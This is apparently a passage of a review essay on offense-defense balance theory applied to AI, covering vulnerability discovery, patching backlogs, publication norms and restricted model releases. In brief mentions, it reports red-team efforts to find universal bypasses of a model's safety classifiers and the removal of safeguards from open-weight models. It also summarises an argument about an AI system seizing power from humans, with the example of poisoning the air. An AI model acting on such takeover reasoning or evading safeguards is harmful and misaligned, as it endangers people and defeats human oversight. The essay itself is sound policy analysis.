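If both sides invest equally, further investment starts to favor the defender once the defender has found half the vulnerabilities. Before that point, the attacker gains more from finding additional vulnerabilities than it loses from the growing overlap with the defender's discoveries. The last column shows that the effort the attacker needs, relative to the defender's, changes with the defender's investment. Against a defender's effort of 5, the attacker can expect a zero day with less than half as much effort, but against an effort of 9 it needs more effort than the defender.

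In 2005, the computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for vulnerabilities, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result when both sides have found only a few of many vulnerabilities, but a different result once defenders can find most of them.

### Invasions

The invasion model works in much the same way. The defender has to guard many points along a border without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker masses its forces at a few points and needs several times as many troops as the defender to break through at any of them. The traditional rule of thumb is three to one, which is a ratio of forces at one place, not a cost ratio for a whole war. Only a limited number of troops can be useful in one place. The measure of success is the size of the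 force that gets through.

Suppose there are ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and at most one unit fits at each point. If each army has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at every point and the attacker can fill two points. The attacker loses 0.4 units at each in breaking through, so 1.2 units get past the line. If each army has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, and a full attacking unit can't break through.

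The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had already argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for a given length of front, and that an attacker can find gaps if there are fewer. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that also produced OD-scaling. Their result supports the pattern better than the simple model does alone.

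Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among many possible landing sites, while the Allies were already concentrated enough to cause congestion on Sword Beach. Germany might have been able to defend every plausible site if both sides had had far larger forces, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims if both forces had been far smaller.

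### Four conditions for OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe then describe any attack as a contest over a set of points that each side can cover to some degree. The points may be places on a border or vulnerabilities in a program. Four conditions are together sufficient for OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: the attacker achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and to gain something there.
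- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

Missile defense probably fails the third condition. Imagine a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. Let P be the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it was sent to stop, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. The expected number of hits is:

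E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.8, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce four expected hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce forty. The same share of missiles gets through, but the ship has to survive ten times as many hits. Equal growth therefore keeps favoring offense unless the defender can pack interceptors densely enough to block every path to the ship. A ship can carry only so many interceptors, and they would probably get in each other's way or destroy one another before they were that dense.

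Swarms of defensive drones might do better than interceptors because they could hover in one area, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. They might eventually fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible but far from certain in this case. It would also matter less if defenders relied mainly on guns or other weapons instead of drones.

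### Why AI makes quantity matter

Technology can change the balance in three ways, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. It can change the contest success function of an existing form, so that armies of the same size get different results with machine guns than with muskets. It can also leave the function unchanged but increase how much both sides invest.

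Offense-defense theorists had mostly studied the first two. This made sense for ground war, where inventions do not directly multiply the number of soldiers. Software is different because running another copy of a program costs very little, and even less as computing gets cheaper. In the model, AI that makes each side ten times better at finding vulnerabilities has the same effect as each side hiring ten times as many researchers. Cheap drones could similarly raise the number of weapons in a battle.

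Changes in quantity may also be easier to forecast. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that armies learn how to use a new kind of weapon partly by trial and error, so nobody can fully foresee its effects. When both sides get more of what they already have, an analyst can at least ask whether the four conditions hold. But the model does not predict when the balance will turn toward defense or show how near that turn is. Estimating either would require knowing what share of all vulnerabilities defenders have already found.

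### The assumptions and the evidence from 2026

AI systems now find many vulnerabilities, so the software model's assumptions can be compared with real data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release after searching its code with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier AI model had led to 22 fixes two releases before. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team concludes that the defects in its software are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all, which would amount to defensive saturation. However, a sharp rise in discoveries would also be expected at the start of the curve, when most vulnerabilities are still hidden.

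The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that correlated discoveries would favor the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same vulnerabilities in the same order, an attacker who put in the same effort as the defender would never gain a zero day. There is some evidence that searches overlap. The security company VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another group found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026), counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases don't show how often searches overlap, and they involve only defenders. Attackers with different tools may find different flaws.

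The assumption that no new vulnerabilities appear is harder to defend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the model to organizations with weaker security, notes that the number of vulnerabilities is finite for any *fixed* system. But programmers keep changing software. If vulnerabilities multiply as fast as the effort to find them, the balance never shifts toward defense. With ten vulnerabilities and an effort of 5 on each side, the attacker expects 2.5 zero days. With twenty vulnerabilities and an effort of 10 on each side, it expects 5. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, with bugs growing more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Anthropic expects AI to help developers catch bugs before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders win in the long run only if they outpace the arrival of new vulnerabilities.

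In the general model, a conflict is also a single round in which both sides commit everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but did not explore this in depth. The order of events matters a great deal with software, because an attacker can exploit a vulnerability until someone fixes it.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a defender who finds a vulnerability has in effect fixed it. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not include this among the three simplifications they name. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May report on the company's program to secure important software, says that the limit on progress is now verifying, reporting and patching vulnerabilities, not finding them. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.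 Of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches.

Later figures, which cover bugs of all severities, show the backlog growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities by May 22, of which 97 were known to be patched. By November 2, the company had reported 5,087, of which 629 were known to be patched (Anthropic 2026). The share known to be patched rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number not known to be patched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

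There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches, because maintainers do not always announce them, and many of the reports are recent. Garrity found only 202 fixed findings in the company's public ledger when its dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had earlier predicted that AI would eventually favor defense, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company has released too few details for anyone to check the data.

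A small change to the formula shows how much depends on patching. Suppose defenders fix only a share p of the vulnerabilities they find. The number that an attacker has found and can still use is then:

min(N, A) × (N − p × min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten vulnerabilities and each side invests an effort of 10, the attacker has none left to use when p is 1, five when p is 0.5, and almost nine when p is 0.12. When p is 0.5 or less, equal growth in effort never shifts the balance toward defense. Maintainers will fix more of the bugs on Anthropic's dashboard in time, so its 12 percent figure is not an estimate of p. But better discovery tools alone will not produce the shift toward defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

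Defenders also differ widely. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, far more than volunteers had patched in open-source projects. This fits Slayton's view that the balance depends on how well organizations are run. A company that can find and fix its own bugs may already benefit from AI while a volunteer project using the same model falls behind.

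These figures don't count what attackers have found, so they don't show which side AI has helped more so far. A zero day also doesn't always lead to a successful attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages for defenders that the model leaves out, including that an attacker may have to get through every layer of defense and that attacks take time. It also lists missing advantages for attackers, such as choosing when and whom to attack.

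### What remains of Jervis's theory

Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe keep this question but drop the assumption that the answer stays the same as spending grows. In Jervis's example of an arms race, the amount is the same in every round, so the successive additions to spending either keep shrinking or keep growing. If the amount depends on how much both sides have already spent, a race could accelerate at first and then slow down as both sides near saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not develop this point, but it follows naturally from their result.

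Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside first-move advantage, as Glaser and Kaufmann had. This omission is important for cyberattacks because a zero day loses its value once the defender finds and fixes the flaw. Whoever holds one therefore has a reason to use it soon, like the owner of exposed bombers in Jervis's example.

The model also leaves out distinguishability, which seems to be low in cybersecurity. The same search for vulnerabilities can serve attack or defense, and the model separates the two only by the label A or D. Slayton argues that attack and defense also require very similar skills, and that a state that enters a rival's networks to protect itself can easily appear to be preparing an attack. In Jervis's terms, the offensive and defensive postures look alike, so the security dilemma remains even when defense has the advantage.

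Garfinkel and Dafoe take no position on whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely, though they cite Fearon's argument that it might make leaders more cautious. Their result about investment can therefore be right even if the theory's main prediction is wrong. They rely more on that prediction in their essay for a wider audience, where they warn that AI could threaten stability by favoring offense.

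## Applying the balance to published research and AI misuse

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both have a technology and both use more of it. Researchers about to publish their work face the earlier question of whether it will help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the offense-defense balance to this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, defining the balance of a piece of knowledge as the relative benefit it gives attackers and defenders in an existing conflict.

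Shevlane and Dafoe change the concept considerably. Their balance describes how one disclosure would change the difficulty of an attack, whereas a cost ratio describes the difficulty itself. The attackers include fraudsters and terrorists as well as states, and the defenders may be companies or ordinary people. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out military instability, Jervis's main subject. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, so a publication that harms security could still be worthwhile.

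They were responding to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions at first because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat.

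### Who gains from a disclosure

Publication adds little danger if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor counterfactual possession. They exclude the common argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

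Attackers also need to understand and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, who may study a detection system to learn how to evade it.

Publication therefore helps attackers of middling ability most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". If a is the chance that a group could use the knowledge once it had it, and d is the chance that it would discover the knowledge unaided, then publication raises the group's chance of being able to attack by a × (1 − d). An unskilled group with a = 0.1 and d = 0 gains 10 percentage points, a capable group with a = 0.8 and d = 0.2 gains 64, and an expert group with a = 1 and d = 0.95 gains only 5. The zone also depends on what the researchers release. Code helps less skilled groups most,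 and trained model weights help groups that cannot afford to train a model.

Published research helps defenders only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. They also need people to work on a solution, a solution that works, and a way to spread it. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

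Nuclear research is a more extreme case. Publishing work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country withstand an attack. Jervis treated secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a defensive advantage because they deter attack. Shevlane and Dafoe mention deterrence only in a footnote and classify nuclear knowledge as favoring offense. Their classification suits misuse better, since a defender can't threaten to retaliate against an attacker it can't identify.

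### Software flaws and AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe think the norm of disclosing software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to write a patch, depends on conditions that often don't hold in AI research.

| | Software flaw | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some states might, but few others could have the original insight |
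| Who can use it? | Almost anyone, if exploit code is available | It depends on whether researchers release a paper, code or a trained model |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often only a partial one, because the weakness is in social life |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people have to change their habits |

Criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice, and a software update can't change that. A system that detects fake speech might require surveillance of calls, and it would sometimes flag real speakers. Attackers can also train their models to evade detectors. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples.

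Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication in computer security does. They do not estimate that fraction. They also do not weight the factors, so two researchers could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

Their account of software has held up less well than their account of AI. By convention, the industry discloses a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update. Maintainers now have large backlogs of unpatched flaws, and AI has made disclosed flaws much easier to exploit. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Disclosure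 can therefore help much less skilled attackers than it could in 2020, while many defenders respond no faster.

### Open weights and restricted access

The same questions arise when a company decides how to release a model. Publishing a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, is the hardest decision to correct because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, if they have access to the best closed models.

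In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, GovAI, the research group that grew out of Dafoe's team at FHI, examined company safety policies that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. This resembles the argument about other groups' publications that Shevlane and Dafoe's rule excludes. GovAI warns that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could follow at once, or small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. However, a company that keeps strict safeguards after a rival has released an equally dangerous model may prevent little misuse, so Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes most sense before anyone has released such a model.

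Companies can also give some users more access than others. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three approaches for AI with cyber capabilities: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default. Defenders would typically need stronger security practices to get more capable models. The proposal responds to developers' tendency to focus on harmful uses without systematically checking whether defenders could adopt a capability safely.

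Anthropic's release of its Mythos models shows such a decision in practice. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In May, Anthropic explained that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

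In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. This estimate of counterfactual possession (when others would have the capability anyway) implies a limit on how long the defenders' head start could last.

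On June 9, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but safety classifiers passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, for vetted defenders. Testers in a bug bounty found no universal way around Fable's safeguards in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, which it could not have done if the weights were open, and then restored it.

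Critics of restricted access mostly doubt that it keeps the capability from attackers. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who must get it elsewhere. A CyberScoop commentary calls restriction a temporary solution and points to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that early research suggests may match the leading American models in cybersecurity. The programmer Simon Willison, however, thought the delay was a reasonable tradeoff for giving trusted teams time to prepare.

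If attackers will soon have similar models anyway, the value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then. Aspen Digital argues in *Beyond Model Restrictions* that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws without speeding up repairs. It criticizes the US government for prioritizing restrictions over helping operators of critical infrastructure. The patching figures from Anthropic's program support the first point, at least for open-source software. Early access gave many defenders more information about their weaknesses than they could use.

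### When a shift toward defense makes things worse

Most people in these debates take for granted that a shift toward defense is good. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this can be false for states. In the simplest version of their model, two identical states each have resources of 1 per period and spend a on arms. In peace they split disputed issues worth v equally. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on, while the winner gets everything and no longer needs arms. A state's expected payoffs from lasting peace and from attacking are:

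Peace = (1 − a + v/2) / (1 − δ)

Attack = 1 − a + p × [v − c + δ(1 + r)] / (1 − δ)

Here p is the attacker's chance of winning, which rises with offensive advantage; c is the cost of war; r is the value of ruling the other state's territory; and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one.

Under these formulas, heavy arms spending in peacetime can make war attractive. Suppose δ is 0.9, v is 0.2, r is 0.5 and c is 0.1. If each state spends 10 percent of its resources on arms, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 63 percent. If each spends 50 percent, that threshold falls to 38 percent, because victory would free the winner from much higher arms spending.

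In the fuller versions, states choose how much to spend on arms, and a war can last for several operations. When defense is very strong, small forces can deter an attack. As offense gets stronger, states need larger forces to keep the peace, and eventually peace breaks down. After that point, more offensive advantage makes war cheaper. Extra forces improve a state's odds most when attacking and defending are equally effective. When offense is strong, attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end sooner, with fewer stalemates.

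Welfare is therefore highest when defense is very strong, lowest when neither offense nor defense has much advantage, and somewhat higher again when offense is very strong. In the middle range, states pay for large forces and fight long, destructive wars.

Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC), which ended when Qin Shi Huang, helped by better siege technology, conquered the whole country in nine years. Van Evera used ancient China as evidence that easy conquest leads to war. Bressler and colleagues agree, but argue that a decisive conquest can be better than centuries of indecisive fighting.

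They urge caution because leaders have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition, as Germany did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. They also say states would do better to unite by agreement. The measure of welfare is a further problem because it averages the winner's gains with the losses of a state that no longer exists. The people of the conquered state might reasonably prefer a costly peace.

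If the model is right, a small shift toward defense can do harm when offense is strong, because it makes wars longer and arms more valuable. Only a shift large enough to make peace stable clearly helps. This result doesn't transfer easily to misuse. Strong offense has a benefit in the model only because one state eliminates its rival and ends the need for arms, whereas a successful bank robbery doesn't end the need for bank security. The rising cost of deterrence is more relevant, since companies may have to spend much more on security even if they prevent every attack.

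Defensive technology built for one conflict can also backfire by making another more dangerous. The essay *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. Another neighbor has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls reduce that risk, so a biological attack becomes more likely. The example is contrived, but it shows why calling a technology "defensive" means little unless we specify the attack.

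### Whether the balance ever changes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will shift the balance much in either direction. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok's broadest evidence is the rate of deaths in war from 1400 to 2013, which varies a great deal but has almost no long-run trend.

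He suggests that the balance is stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader must hold what it has conquered, and hackers need good security of their own. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that defenders adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier.

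Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war do not measure the balance. The balance usually describes a pair of states and a particular territory, so a worldwide death rate can't measure it. Strong offense may cause more wars, but strong defense can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. In Bressler and colleagues' model, similar losses could also occur on either side of the worst point. O'Keefe suggests measuring changes in territory instead, and notes that Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. But territory can also become concentrated because governments get better at ruling large areas.

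O'Keefe also argues that a long-run average does little to help a society that a stronger society destroys during a brief period of offensive advantage. His main concern is an AI system trying to seize power from humans. Such a system might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. For instance, if it no longer needed human labor, it could poison the air with little danger to itself.

Tabarrok's evidence counts against predictions that every major technology will make the world much more violent, but it doesn't show that the balance stayed the same. His explanation also fits states better than individuals. As Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Tabarrok's post, someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. Defenders can adapt only if they have the money and notice the threat in time.

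### Defining the balance for misuse

Glaser and Kaufmann's specifications can help check whether the balance for misuse is measurable. The attacker's goal is the easiest to specify. An analyst can ask what it costs to steal a certain sum from a bank or to shut down a hospital's computers. No single figure could cover all "AI misuse", because the balance for voice fraud has little to do with the balance for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, but that would not show which side has the advantage in cyberattacks.

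The actors are harder to specify. Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should consider the whole population of attackers, because a disclosure that adds nothing to a state's abilities may help many less capable groups. Defenders also vary. Suppose 1,000 organizations use a program with a known flaw and 95 percent of them install the patch. An attacker targeting one particular organization will probably fail, but an attacker who will accept any victim still has 50 to choose from. The balance favors defense in the first case and offense in the second, even though the technology and the defenders are the same.

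The analyst also has to know what losses the attacker will accept. A failed invasion can destroy an army, whereas a failed hacking attempt often does the attacker little harm, and AI makes it easy to try again. There is also usually no final outcome comparable to the end of a war, so estimating the harm per year would make more sense than estimating who wins.

Glaser and Kaufmann assume optimal play, meaning that both sides make the best use of what they have. Of their specifications, this one fits misuse worst. If every defender played optimally, a software flaw would soon be harmless once a patch was published. But attackers still exploit patched flaws because many organizations are slow to update, so an offense-defense ratio calculated for ideal defenders would leave out much of the danger.

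Researchers can meet nearly all the specifications in an artificial contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in competitions where each side attacks the other's systems while keeping its own running. It found no statistically significant difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended without disrupting service. This is evidence against the idea that AI always favors attackers, although a test can miss a real difference. But the contest put both sides under the same constraints, and a hospital with old equipment and slow updates faces very different ones.

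For a real software flaw, an analyst could instead compare how long attackers need to write an exploit with how long users take to install the patch. In at least one case, AI has cut the time to write an exploit to half an hour. Installation time is harder to determine. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard counts the patches that maintainers have released, but the company cautions that users may not have widely installed them.
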